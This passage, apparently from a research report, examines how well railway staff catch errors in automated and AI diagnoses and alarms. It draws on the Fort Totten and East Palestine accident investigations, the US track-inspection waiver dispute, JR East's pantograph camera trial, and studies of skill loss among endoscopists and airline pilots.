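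The design addresses several complaints that signallers made about ARS, including that its reasons were hidden and its controls were crude. But a visible reason helps a dispatcher catch an error only if it shows what is wrong. If the system gives "platform 4 is free" as its reason when platform 4 is closed, the dispatcher still has to know or find out about the closure.

Larger European demonstrations have focused on other results. *BP report from mainline capacity assessment including testing OC* (2026), from the EU's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, covers simulations of a Dutch corridor and a Swedish main line, and demonstrations in which people worked with traffic management and automatic train operation. It reports shorter running times and better use of capacity. Europe's Rail also describes demonstrations in which software proposed or carried out corrective actions and significantly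 reduced dispatchers' workload. Some of that reduction could come from dispatchers checking less, as could some of the time JR East hopes to save.

### How little of the evidence concerns railways

*Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025), a review of research on AI in control rooms, found few railway studies. Its search of four databases in May 2025 found 81 relevant studies from all industries. The review concentrated on the 43 published since 2015, and analysed 25 that dealt in some depth with trust, explanations or situation awareness, which is how well operators understand what is happening and what will happen next. Two of the 25 were about railways, compared with four each for nuclear plants and electricity networks.

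One of the two railway studies, by Wood and colleagues (2018), tried to strengthen users' trust by involving them in the design of a system. The other, by Sobrie and Verschelde (2024), is described by Mancuso and colleagues as combining personalised explanations with comparisons between colleagues, and using interviews to explore how people understood and trusted the system.

The review does not cover all railway research. Balfe's 2015 simulator study is not among the 25, perhaps because route-setting software did not match search terms about AI and decision support. The review also favoured studies of trust, explanations and situation awareness, so it could have left out a study that only counted rejected recommendations.

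Despite those limits, the review shows that researchers measure trust mainly with questionnaires and interviews. Only 11 of the 25 studies used what the reviewers considered a user-centred assessment. A questionnaire alone cannot show whether dispatchers catch an AI adviser's mistakes. A dispatcher who reports high trust may still catch most of them, and one who distrusts the adviser may approve its plans anyway because constant phone calls leave little time to check them.

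Balfe's work measured workload, behaviour, performance and trust. AI4REALNET has published a way to evaluate people but has not yet reported how dispatchers performed. None of the railway results described here comes from a test that deliberately gave controllers wrong advice and counted how many caught it, so they provide no catch rate or false-override rate for the second-check formula.

Air traffic control is a closer comparison. In an experiment cited by Balfe, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers software that detected conflicts between aircraft. The software improved their performance only when it identified every conflict correctly. This suggests that imperfect advice may not help even experienced professionals, but train dispatchers have different information and are usually protected by an interlocking.

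Staff shortages limited Balfe's study to six participants, and a railway experiment would need more. If six dispatchers each saw one wrong plan and four rejected it, the observed catch rate would be 67%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 96%. Showing each dispatcher many wrong plans would produce more data, but would probably overstate the catch rate on an ordinary shift, when errors are rarer.

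## Maintenance records: alarms, inspection data and missed defects

Maintenance alarms are easier to judge afterwards than recovery plans, because a technician can open the bearing or measure the track. Railways have also had people reviewing alarms from automatic sensors for decades, so the evidence includes accidents that happened while someone was reviewing them. Most of this equipment compares readings with fixed limits and is not modern AI, but either way the reviewer has to decide which warnings deserve action.

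### From sensor to repair

Railways in the United States routinely measure track geometry with a vehicle that records the distance between the rails, their relative height, and how straight and level they are. Software raises an alarm when a measurement is outside the limit for that type of track. A trained person reviews the data and discards readings that look like errors. Someone then measures the track by hand. If the defect is real, the railway slows the trains and issues a work order for the repair. In newer systems a trained model replaces the fixed limit, but the later steps can stay the same.

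The reviewer sees only the readings that raised an alarm, so the dangerous mistake they can make is dismissing a real alarm (a false override).

Most alarms can be false even if the software is fairly accurate, because nearly all track is sound. Inspection cars run by the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US railway safety regulator, surveyed 188,146 miles in the first 11 months of 2024 and recorded 8,452 geometry defects (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024). If each defect was in a separate 100-foot stretch of track, about one stretch in 1,200 was defective.

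Suppose software checks a million such stretches, or about 19,000 miles. It raises an alarm for 95% of the defective stretches and 1% of the sound ones. A reviewer then dismisses 95% of the false alarms and passes on 90% of the real ones.

| | Defective stretches | Sound stretches | Share that are really defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All track | 850 | 999,150 | 0.09% |
| Software raises an alarm | 808 | 9,992 | 7% |
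| Reviewer passes the alarm on | 727 | 500 | 59% |

More than 90% of the software's alarms are false. For half of them to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.08%.

The reviewer spares the track crews about 9,500 wasted trips but also dismisses 81 real defects. The software had already missed 42, so the review nearly triples the number of missed defects, to 123. Reviewing every alarm at two minutes each takes 360 hours. A reviewer with less time has to go faster or leave alarms unread. A reviewer who has just dismissed a dozen false alarms will probably also expect the next one to be false (the low-prevalence effect).

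Railways tend to publish only part of such a table. On China's high-speed lines, software analyses radar data and video from 56,000 cameras to detect people and objects on the track. *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作* (安, 2026) reports that staff had dealt with nearly 310,000 valid alarms by April 2026. Without the number of false alarms and missed intrusions, we can't tell how hard the reviewers' job is or how well they do it.

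### Fort Totten: a fault among thousands of alarms

On 22 June 2009, a metro train in Washington, D.C., ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that a 738-foot track circuit had failed to detect the stopped train.

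A track circuit sends an electrical signal along the rails. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the equipment treats the track as occupied when the signal stops arriving. At Fort Totten the signal kept arriving while a train was on the track, and the equipment reported the track as empty. The automatic train protection relied on the same circuit, so it let the second train approach at speed.

NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes the controllers' screens. Each track circuit appeared as a small block, red if occupied and grey if empty, and a train was a row of red blocks with a number. The software raised an alarm when the pattern made no sense. Each week, there were about 5,000 alarms for circuits that appeared occupied with no train there and about 3,000 for circuits that appeared empty when a train should have been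 on them. That averages one alarm every 76 seconds, although each control desk received only those for its own area. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits produced most of the alarms.

The metro had classified these alarms as minor. If nobody responded to a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. The faulty circuits also made the software display more than 1,000 nonexistent trains a week. To remove these "ghost trains", the software deleted any train whose blocks had all gone blank for 30 seconds, without raising an alarm. It could also delete a real train that stopped entirely inside a failed circuit. The train that was hit had stopped in this way, according to the NTSB findings reproduced in *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*.

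The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to know about the coming collision or to warn either driver. A more attentive controller would probably not have changed the outcome. A controller watching every alarm would have had at most a minute to pick out the one that mattered. The screen was also not an independent check on the train protection, because both got their information from the same circuit.

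Maintenance staff had a much better chance of catching the fault, because they had five days. The circuit began to fail on 17 June, after a crew replaced a part and increased the transmitter's power, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US safety board determines DC Metro crash was failure*. At its usual rate, the system would have produced about 5,700 other track-circuit alarms before the crash. Train drivers did not report the fault either, because brief losses of the signal that sets a train's speed were common.

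Tyson (2010) reported in the *Washington Post* that two work crews were at the site during those five days and could have found the fault with the right test. The metro had developed that test after a near-collision in 2005 but had not widely adopted it. The circuit had not failed completely. When investigators laid a conductor across the rails to imitate a train, the circuit detected it at the transmitter end but not in the middle, so a technician who checked only the transmitter end would have found nothing wrong.

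AI that sorts alarms, like the agent JR East and Hitachi are testing, might help in such a case by separating a newly failed circuit from the 100 that fail all the time. But if its developers train it on past records, in which nearly all these alarms turned out to be harmless, it could also learn to rank the new alarm last.

### East Palestine: an alert that required no action

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying vinyl chloride derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing on its 23rd car failed. Detectors beside the track had measured the bearing's temperature three times. *Trains* magazine gives the detectors' positions and the first reading, and Salem News' *NTSB draft report concludes hot wheel bearing caused derailment, vent-and-burn unnecessary* (2024) gives the second. The third can be calculated from the total rise of 215°F reported in Christian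 Science Monitor's *NTSB report*.

| Detector | Bearing temperature above the surrounding air | Time since the previous detector, at 47 mph | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milepost 79.9 | 38°F | – | No alert |
| Milepost 69.0, Salem | 103°F | 14 minutes | Non-critical alert to an analyst |
| Milepost 49.8, East Palestine | About 253°F | 25 minutes | Critical alarm, moments before the derailment |

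The Salem alert went to a desk in Atlanta staffed by one analyst, who was working from home and monitoring every detector on Norfolk Southern's network. He did not see the alert, according to PBS's *Norfolk Southern botched call to blow open vinyl chloride tanks*. He had no formal breaks and told investigators that he often ran to get his lunch and hurried back.

If the analyst had seen the alert, he would have had about 25 minutes before the train reached the next detector, probably enough time to contact the crew and stop the train. But the railway's rules required no action after a single elevated reading, so if he had followed them, he would have let the train continue.

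An analyst with more freedom to act could have compared the two readings. The bearing had warmed by 65°F in 11 miles, which is more worrying than a reading of 103°F by itself. Whether such a rise justifies stopping a train depends on how often sound bearings warm as quickly. If this happens several times a day across the network, the railway would stop many trains unnecessarily.

The second reading was also too low. An NTSB investigator said the bearing was hotter than the Salem detector recorded and should in theory have triggered a critical alarm. Staff at the desk, however careful, could not have corrected the reading without other information, such as a report from someone who could see the train.

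The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1813* (2024) lists the desk's procedures and staffing as possible contributing factors. Norfolk Southern has since put two people on duty and was aiming for three. The extra staff make a missed alert less likely, but they don't change the required response to an alert or make the detectors more accurate. Roll Call's *NTSB says bad sensor, poor response worsened East Palestine wreck* (2024) reports that federal rules did not require the detectors and that each railway set its own alarm limits. The NTSB recommended standards for the detectors and rules for how railways respond to their alerts.

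### How staff deal with alarms in ordinary work

Dadashi, Wilson, Golightly and Sharples (2016), in *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, studied ordinary alarms in the control room for a railway's electricity supply, whereas accident reports concentrate on the rare alarm that mattered. They observed and filmed operators at work, and described the strategies operators use to decide what an alarm means and how to respond. These strategies depend on the situation, including what else is happening at the time. The study helps designers understand the work, but it does not report how often operators dismiss real faults.

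In a related laboratory experiment, *Seeing the woods for the trees* (2017), Dadashi, Golightly and Sharples varied how much information people received while they solved a railway alarm problem. People did better when they saw only the information relevant to their task. This supports filtering, but the designer has to know in advance what will be relevant. At Fort Totten, the rule that filtered out ghost trains also hid a real train that met the same conditions.

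The FRA asked a human-factors team at the Volpe Center, a US government transport research institute, to identify what could cause hazards in visual and automated track inspection. The team concluded that automation could make inspection safer and more efficient, according to AASHTO Journal's *Volpe Center*.

### What machines and inspectors find on US track

US rules require people to inspect most busy main lines by eye twice a week, on foot or from a vehicle. Railways may also run track geometry machines as often as they like, and all the largest railways use them. Railways and unions disagree about whether railways that do more machine inspections should be allowed to do fewer human ones.

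Track geometry measurement systems measure geometry better than human inspectors do. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) standard for these systems requires repeated runs over the same place to agree within an eighth of an inch, a difference few people could see from a moving vehicle. But inspectors also look for many other problems, such as loose fasteners, decayed crossties, cracked joints, worn switches and blocked drains. The FRA's proposed rule *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024) describes the systems as no substitute for visual inspection. The FRA's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) concluded that no combination of available technologies could detect every defect covered by the rules.

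The track workers' union, BMWED, often says that machines can detect only 26% of track defects. *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), from TTD, a federation of transport unions, more carefully puts the figure at 26% of the *types* of defect an inspector can find. SMART-TD (2025), another union, quotes BMWED's president as saying that there are 27 types, so the machines probably detect seven. A share of types does not show how common or how dangerous each type is.

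The railways' statistic comes from Gordon (2025), in *TGMS Waiver Petition*, a request to the FRA from the Association of American Railroads. It quotes a court's statement that automated inspection on BNSF, one of the largest US railways, found 200 defects for every one found by eye. BMWED replies with figures in which inspectors found far more than the machines. BMWED took these from records that BNSF and Union Pacific filed before reducing their inspections:

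| | BNSF | Union Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| All defects found by inspectors | 7,142 | 645 |
| Geometry defects found by inspectors | 156 | 16 |
| Defects found by machines | 719 | 35 |

Inspectors found about ten times as many defects as the machines on BNSF and 18 times as many on Union Pacific, but about 98% of the defects inspectors found did not involve geometry. The machines found more than four times as many geometry defects as the inspectors on BNSF and about twice as many on Union Pacific. The union's own figures therefore support the railways on geometry, although the ratios are far below 200 to one. They support the union on all other defects.

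In the BNSF records, inspectors found at least 42 geometry defects serious enough to reduce the permitted speed by two or more classes, while the machines found 10. Inspectors visit the track more often, so they may have reached these defects first. To compare the two fairly, a railway would have to send both over the same track within a day or so, then have a third party look for defects that both had missed.

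### What the trials measured

From 2018, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) allowed six large railways to test more frequent machine inspections combined with fewer visual ones. Gordon reports that geometry defects on the track in these programmes fell by 92%, from 3.08 per 100 miles beforehand to 0.24 over the life of the programmes. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports a smaller drop of 63% on BNSF's line between Los Angeles and Chicago. By the time the FRA published *Track Inspection Test Program* (2021), no derailments related to track geometry had occurred on any of the test lines.

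These results are good evidence that frequent machine inspection reduces geometry defects, but much weaker evidence that railways can safely reduce visual inspections. Several of the railways never went below the required number of visual inspections, and CSX did not try to. On those lines, any improvement came from adding machine inspections. The test lines also started in better condition than the industry average of 5.91 defects per 100 miles.

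A more basic problem is the trials' measure, a count of geometry defects. If inspectors come less often, more loose fasteners and cracked joints will probably go undiscovered for longer, but that count will not rise until the rails move. The trials could therefore look successful even if the inspectors' part of the work was getting worse.

The Association of American Railroads' *How Autonomous Track Inspection Improves Freight Rail Safety* counters that problems with ballast (the stones under the track), crossties and spikes usually show up in the track geometry too. Gordon adds that the conditions that machines cannot detect develop more slowly. The unions point to washouts and obstructions, which can appear overnight, and argue that inspectors notice problems before they become defects. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how quickly each type of defect becomes dangerous, which the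 defect counts do not measure.

If inspections are evenly spaced, a new defect waits an average of 1.75 days for the next one when they are twice a week, and 3.5 days when they are weekly. If an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing the defect on each visit, the average time to discovery is about 5 days with twice-weekly inspections and about 10 days with weekly ones. The extra five days hardly matter for a crosstie that decays over years, but they matter a great deal for a cracked joint that could break within a week.

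Fewer visual inspections also have benefits. Inspectors work on or beside active track, where trains can hit them. In the trials, they occupied the track for about a quarter less time once visual inspections became weekly, according to Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety*. Railways also want to send inspectors to switches and joints, where people are most useful. But the unions point out that railways can run the machines more often without cutting inspections.

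### The regulator's decision

An advisory group with members from railways and unions met 11 times and failed to agree. In April 2025 the railways asked for permission to reduce visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request on 5 December 2025 with a five-year waiver.

| | Railways' proposal | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
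| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Machine inspections | Once a month | Once a month |
| Most geometry defects allowed per 100 miles | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Most serious geometry defects allowed per 100 miles | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| If a railway exceeds a limit | It resumes normal visual inspections after two months | It resumes them the next week |
| Time to act on a defect | 72 hours, or 48 if serious | 24 hours, or at once if serious |

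The waiver requires human checks at two points. A trained person must review all the machine's data and treat every reading outside the limits as a defect unless the review shows that it is an error. One such error is a sudden jump in the measured distance between the rails at a frog, the part of a switch where two rails cross. Someone must then check every remaining defect at the track.

The time limits start only when the reviewer has validated the data. If a reading waits two days for review, the railway still has 24 hours after that to act, although the FRA requires the review to be prompt. The agency's much stricter 2024 proposal would have made railways act within an hour of the machine passing over a defect, and the FRA estimated that they would need 94 more employees.

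The field checks will show how many false alarms get past the reviewers, but not how many real defects they dismiss, because the waiver does not require a visit to places where a reviewer has called the reading an error. Railways could visit a random sample of these places. As a partial check, the FRA can also run its own inspection cars over the same lines and compare the results.

The FRA is treating weekly inspection as a test and will decide after the first year whether further reductions are appropriate. It also warned that a railway that keeps its usual visual inspections cannot use its results as evidence that fewer inspections are safe.

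### The first results, and what they can settle

Union Pacific began operating under the waiver on 29 March 2026, and BNSF began on its southern lines a week later. CSX planned to follow on 1 July. BMWED estimates that the waiver would then cover nearly a third of the largest US railways' track.

BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) reports that inspectors found about 3,573 defects in the first month and machines found about 454. The union's website gives lower first-month figures for the same two railways, totalling 3,170 and 247. Both sets of figures combine geometry defects with all other kinds. BMWED also reports that inspectors found defects on track the machines had already covered, and treats this as evidence that the machines do not detect defects earlier. That is right if these were geometry defects already present when the machine passed, but the machine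 could not have measured loose bolts or defects that developed later.

The gaps in coverage are a stronger criticism. BNSF reported more than 1,000 miles that its machines had not tested, and Union Pacific more than 100. The waiver replaces one visual inspection a week with a monthly machine inspection, but the machine inspections had not happened on these lines. BMWED says the FRA had to monitor the railways so that they did not reduce visual inspections there.

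Three of Union Pacific's routes also exceeded the limit for serious defects in the first month. Under the waiver, inspectors must go back to inspecting such routes twice a week until the figures improve. This safeguard depends on the railway still having enough trained inspectors.

Derailments are harder to interpret. BMWED counted three on Union Pacific's waiver lines in just over a month, but without knowing their causes and how many derailments those lines usually have, we cannot tell whether fewer inspections played a part. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that four trains derailed just west of Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them after the waiver took effect there on 2 August. But Norfolk Southern told the newspaper that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the machines only as a supplement. If that is right, fewer inspections cannot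 have caused either of the later two derailments.

BMWED supports the Secure Tracks Act, a bill in Congress that would write the twice-weekly inspections into law. If it passes soon, railways will keep the inspectors' checks, but the FRA will lose the chance to use the waiver to learn how much difference the second weekly visit makes.

### Cameras and drones on the Yamanote line

JR East's newest inspection system uses AI to screen images. In May 2025, an overhead wire fault on the Yamanote line damaged several pantographs, the frames on train roofs that collect current. Railway Pro's *Japan is using AI and drones to get trains back on track* reports that the incident affected about 250,000 passengers. JR East had no equipment to monitor the pantographs, so staff could take a long time to learn of the damage, and then had to inspect the whole line on foot to find its source.

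JR East planned to begin a trial in April 2026 with cameras near Shimbashi, Ebisu, Mejiro and Uguisudani stations. One AI model finds the pantograph in each image, and another picks out those that show damage. The system then alerts the control centre. From autumn 2026, control-room staff were to inspect the equipment with drones flown from docks beside the line, and share the video with colleagues on tablets and computers.

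JR East's 30% target comes from one simulation, in which the cameras and drones saved about two hours on an incident that had taken about seven hours to resolve. JR East did not report how often the AI misses damage or raises a false alarm.

The human follow-up should catch false alarms well, because the drone gives staff a direct view of the equipment instead of another reading from the same camera. The follow-up does not help when the AI misses damage, and the pantograph may then continue round the loop, possibly damaging more of the wire.

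A missed defect can also send staff to the wrong place. JR East intends to use an alert's location to decide which part of the line to inspect. Suppose a faulty wire before Ebisu damages a pantograph, and the AI misses the damage at Ebisu but detects it at Mejiro. Staff would have reason to search between Ebisu and Mejiro, and would find nothing wrong with the wire however carefully they looked. To guard against this, they could check the Ebisu images themselves before deciding where to send the drone.

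## Does relying on automated diagnosis erode the skill needed to check it?

Most technicians learned to question a diagnosis by finding faults themselves, and they get less of this practice when software finds the faults for them. Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with examples from process plants and aircraft.

Designers, she argues, automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the rest. Operators then have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. They usually take over because something has gone wrong with the plant, which calls for unusual actions and more skill than normal operation does. But because they normally only watch, they are less practised than the people who used to run the plant by hand. An operator who is out of practice may also overcorrect, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or the correction is causing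 the plant's odd behaviour.

Bainbridge applied similar reasoning to diagnosis. People recall knowledge best when they use it often, and they build it by acting and seeing the results, so classroom lessons alone do little. The automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them manually, and she saw no reason to expect later generations to have the same skills. She concluded that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because its operators would rarely step in.

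The argument has exceptions. Operators who deal with alarms all day stay in practice through their normal work, and technicians may too if their software covers only part of the equipment, as JR East's first system did.

A fairly small loss of skill could determine whether a human check is worth having. Suppose the dispatcher in the worked example gets worse at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, and d′ falls from 2.13 to 1.5. If the dispatcher still rejects 3% of the right diagnoses, the share of wrong ones caught drops from 60% to about 35%. The 1,000 diagnoses then lead to about 61 errors, compared with 50 if the railway had always followed the AI.

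### Three kinds of loss

An experienced technician may get worse at finding faults after a few years with the software. To measure this, researchers would have to test technicians without the software, both before they start using it and a few years later, and compare them with technicians who never had it.

A new technician who relies on diagnostic software may never become good at finding faults. A before-and-after test cannot detect this, because the technician had no earlier skill to lose. Researchers would have to compare beginners who trained with the software to those who trained without it.

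A railway may also stop employing people who can find faults unaided, for example by leaving senior posts empty once the software handles most cases. Every remaining technician could then score as well as before on skill tests, but there might be nobody experienced to phone when the software fails at night. Staffing and call-out records would show this.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

Much of the recent debate draws on a medical study. Endoscopists use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was used, so the same doctors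 kept doing some examinations without it.

The researchers compared only the unaided examinations, from about three months before the AI was introduced and three months after. The 19 endoscopists, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

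Other changes during those months could also explain the drop in detection. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors were busier, and the new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which would happen if their earlier rates had been high by chance.

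Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors' unaided work has deteriorated. But if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, the detection rates with and without AI would both be low even if no one had lost skill. Comparison with a centre that never received the AI would have helped to separate these explanations. Three of the researchers later called the study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it.

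Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to the AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. A letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), proposes another explanation, that doctors shift their effort to other parts of the job, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel lining. It considers this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading.

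Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether any loss of skill lasts in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The figures are the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

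| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first and last periods, although the experienced doctors' results do not rule out a modest loss. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work. A drop in attention could appear while doctors are still using AI and disappear once it is removed.

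*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Japanese centre that used AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Adenoma detection in the other rooms did not decline. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 endoscopists, and those who started with high detection rates continued to improve without AI. However, three years of extra experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

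Together, these studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to suffer a large, lasting loss of skill. A temporary loss of attention is more plausible, and would matter to a railway when its software fails. But all three studies measured how well doctors search without AI, rather than how well they reject its mistakes.

There is less evidence about beginners. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they were no better after using it than before. The trial had no group of beginners who trained without AI, so it cannot show whether the AI held them back. Some doctors did very few examinations in the last period, in one case only 14. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to look for the AI's markings instead of for polyps.

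### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Finding a signalling fault differs from spotting a polyp because the technician has to make sense of readings that may conflict. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested a more similar task. Sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots flew a simulator with different parts of the automation removed. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

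The pilots could still handle the aircraft. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the guidance display off, yet without these aids the pilots strayed off course in only one of 48 assignments during the arrival. They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, and only one made no navigation errors. Nearly all could operate the older radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were in the procedure and what came next. Four failed to set the right course for the final approach, and six did not fly the published heading after breaking off the landing.

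The researchers also made instruments fail and switched off the warnings that would normally report the failures. The pilots' ability to notice a problem held up better than their ability to diagnose it. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 were seen comparing it with the working altimeters. Twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who were not seen making the comparison. With a faulty heading indicator, 15 noticed a problem, ten cross-checked and nine diagnosed it.

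Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. They cite a 1971 experiment that comes closer, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' handling held up well, but their memory for procedures and their other mental skills had declined significantly.

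Manual flying skill also fades, but detecting this takes finer measurement. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand and scored how far they deviated from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. If fault-finding is similar, a technician's years of service are a poor guide to whether they can still work without the software, and how recently they traced a fault unaided would be a better one.

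But practice has to resemble the problem. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that airline training covers a few familiar failures and does not prepare pilots for others.

### The missing railway measurements

No published study appears to have tested how well railway technicians, dispatchers or signallers perform without assistance, both before and after they began using automated diagnosis. The railway literature mostly treats deskilling as an expected effect.

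Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) list the erosion of drivers' skills among the risks of trains that drive themselves under a driver's supervision, in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*. They base this warning on a desk analysis of how the job would change in Sweden. Their simulator study in the Netherlands involved controllers, but it measured things such as workload and trust. Conference slides on railway automation from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, cite Bainbridge for the same concern and add no measurements.

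*Modelling decision making within rail maintenance control rooms* studies the work more directly, using observation and interviews in three types of control centre with different technology. It identifies the faults that operators found hardest and describes how people diagnose faults with the tools they have, but does not track their skill over time. The American unions' figures on track inspection count the defects inspectors found, so they do not show whether individual inspectors are getting better or worse either.

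By contrast, Europe's Rail's *Human Capital Report Series Impact Analysis* (2019) forecast that new technology would raise the demands on staff in every railway job except train driving. This was a judgement about what jobs would require, and staff can have fewer chances to acquire skill even when their jobs demand more of it.

In the European Union Agency for Railways' *Automation across cognitive, organisational and physical use cases* (2025), David Golightly describes staff in freight yards moving from routine maintenance to jobs triggered by a monitoring system. This spares them unnecessary work, and Golightly expects the new technology to attract recruits. But someone who opens only faulty equipment may have little sense of how healthy equipment looks and behaves, which would make the system's diagnoses harder to check.

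A railway could measure any loss of diagnostic skill fairly cheaply by having technicians solve a set of simulated faults without AI before it introduces the software, then repeating the test each year with new faults. It could run the same tests at a depot that does not have the software yet.

### Expertise that would have gone anyway

A railway that does without AI may still lack experts. Rail Engineer (2018) reported that most countries were short of signal engineers. It attributed the shortage to the loss of training routes from the days when one organisation ran the whole railway and many engineers stayed for life, and to the rise of small companies that could not afford trainees. Neither cause involved AI. A railway that has already lost its experienced fault-finders may get better diagnoses from software than from the staff it can hire.

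Software can also preserve some of what retiring staff know. JR East's *JR 東日本と NEC、運行管理の高度化に向けて クラウド・AI 技術を活用した業務支援システムを構築* (2020) describes a system the company built with the electronics firm NEC because a new generation was replacing experienced dispatchers in its Tokyo control centre. The companies used AI to digitise manuals and about ten years of documents on disruptions. During a disruption, the system shows what dispatchers did in similar cases and what they learned. In quiet periods, staff can use the same material for training. Beginners could gain a lot from this, since few dispatchers would experience ten years' worth of rare disruptions themselves.

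How much trainees learn probably depends on whether they try to solve the case before seeing the answer. Bainbridge warned that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking for themselves. Trainees get that practice when they study a past disruption, write a plan and then compare it with what the dispatchers did, but if the suggestion arrives during a live disruption, with trains already queuing, they will probably just use it. JR East announced the system three days before it went into service and had no results to report on either use. The company later hoped that inexperienced staff would match experts with AI help, but this concerns how well they perform while using the software, and the Norwegian beginners also performed better with software.

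Some skills do become unnecessary. Train drivers have traditionally had to know their routes in detail. Carmichael's *Preparing for ETCS* reports RSSB research on how this changes under the European Train Control System, which gives drivers their instructions on a screen in the cab. The team used Britain's East Coast Main Line as its example and found that some route-knowledge requirements may become redundant and others can be relaxed. A railway would still have to decide which parts of that knowledge drivers need in degraded mode.

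### The skills a person needs to reject a diagnosis

Rejecting a wrong diagnosis takes less skill than finding the right one. Suppose a set of points will not move fully across, and the software blames a broken motor winding. A technician who measures a high current, and knows that a motor with a broken winding draws none, can reject the diagnosis without knowing that a stone has jammed the points. The technician needs an idea of what the readings would be if the software were right, and must be able to choose a measurement that could prove it wrong.

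They also need to know where each reading comes from. At Fort Totten, the controllers' screens and the train protection relied on the same faulty track circuit, so agreement between them did not show that either was right. Britain's rail skills academy includes this kind of knowledge in its standard for advanced signalling technicians, who must understand the interfaces between signalling systems and the rest of the railway and be able to carry out complex integrity checks and tests (NSAR, 2020). These tasks are more like the cross-checking and diagnosis that gave the airline pilots trouble than the handling skills they kept.

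A technician can more safely forget details that are easy to look up and confirm, such as the order of steps in a manual or the date of a similar fault. Software retrieves these well, and a wrong page number does little harm if the technician still understands the test they are looking up.

Recovery plans need a different kind of check, because a dispatcher cannot repeat ADA-PMB's search. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task" because the computer is given the decision for its ability to weigh more factors than a person can, and a person must then confirm that it decided correctly. The dispatcher can only judge whether the plan is acceptable, using information the program lacks, such as news that a platform has just closed.

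That knowledge goes out of date within minutes, and past training can't replace it. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A dispatcher who looks at the traffic only when a recommendation appears has to judge the plan without that preparation.

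## Accident investigations: human decisions after automatic protection fails

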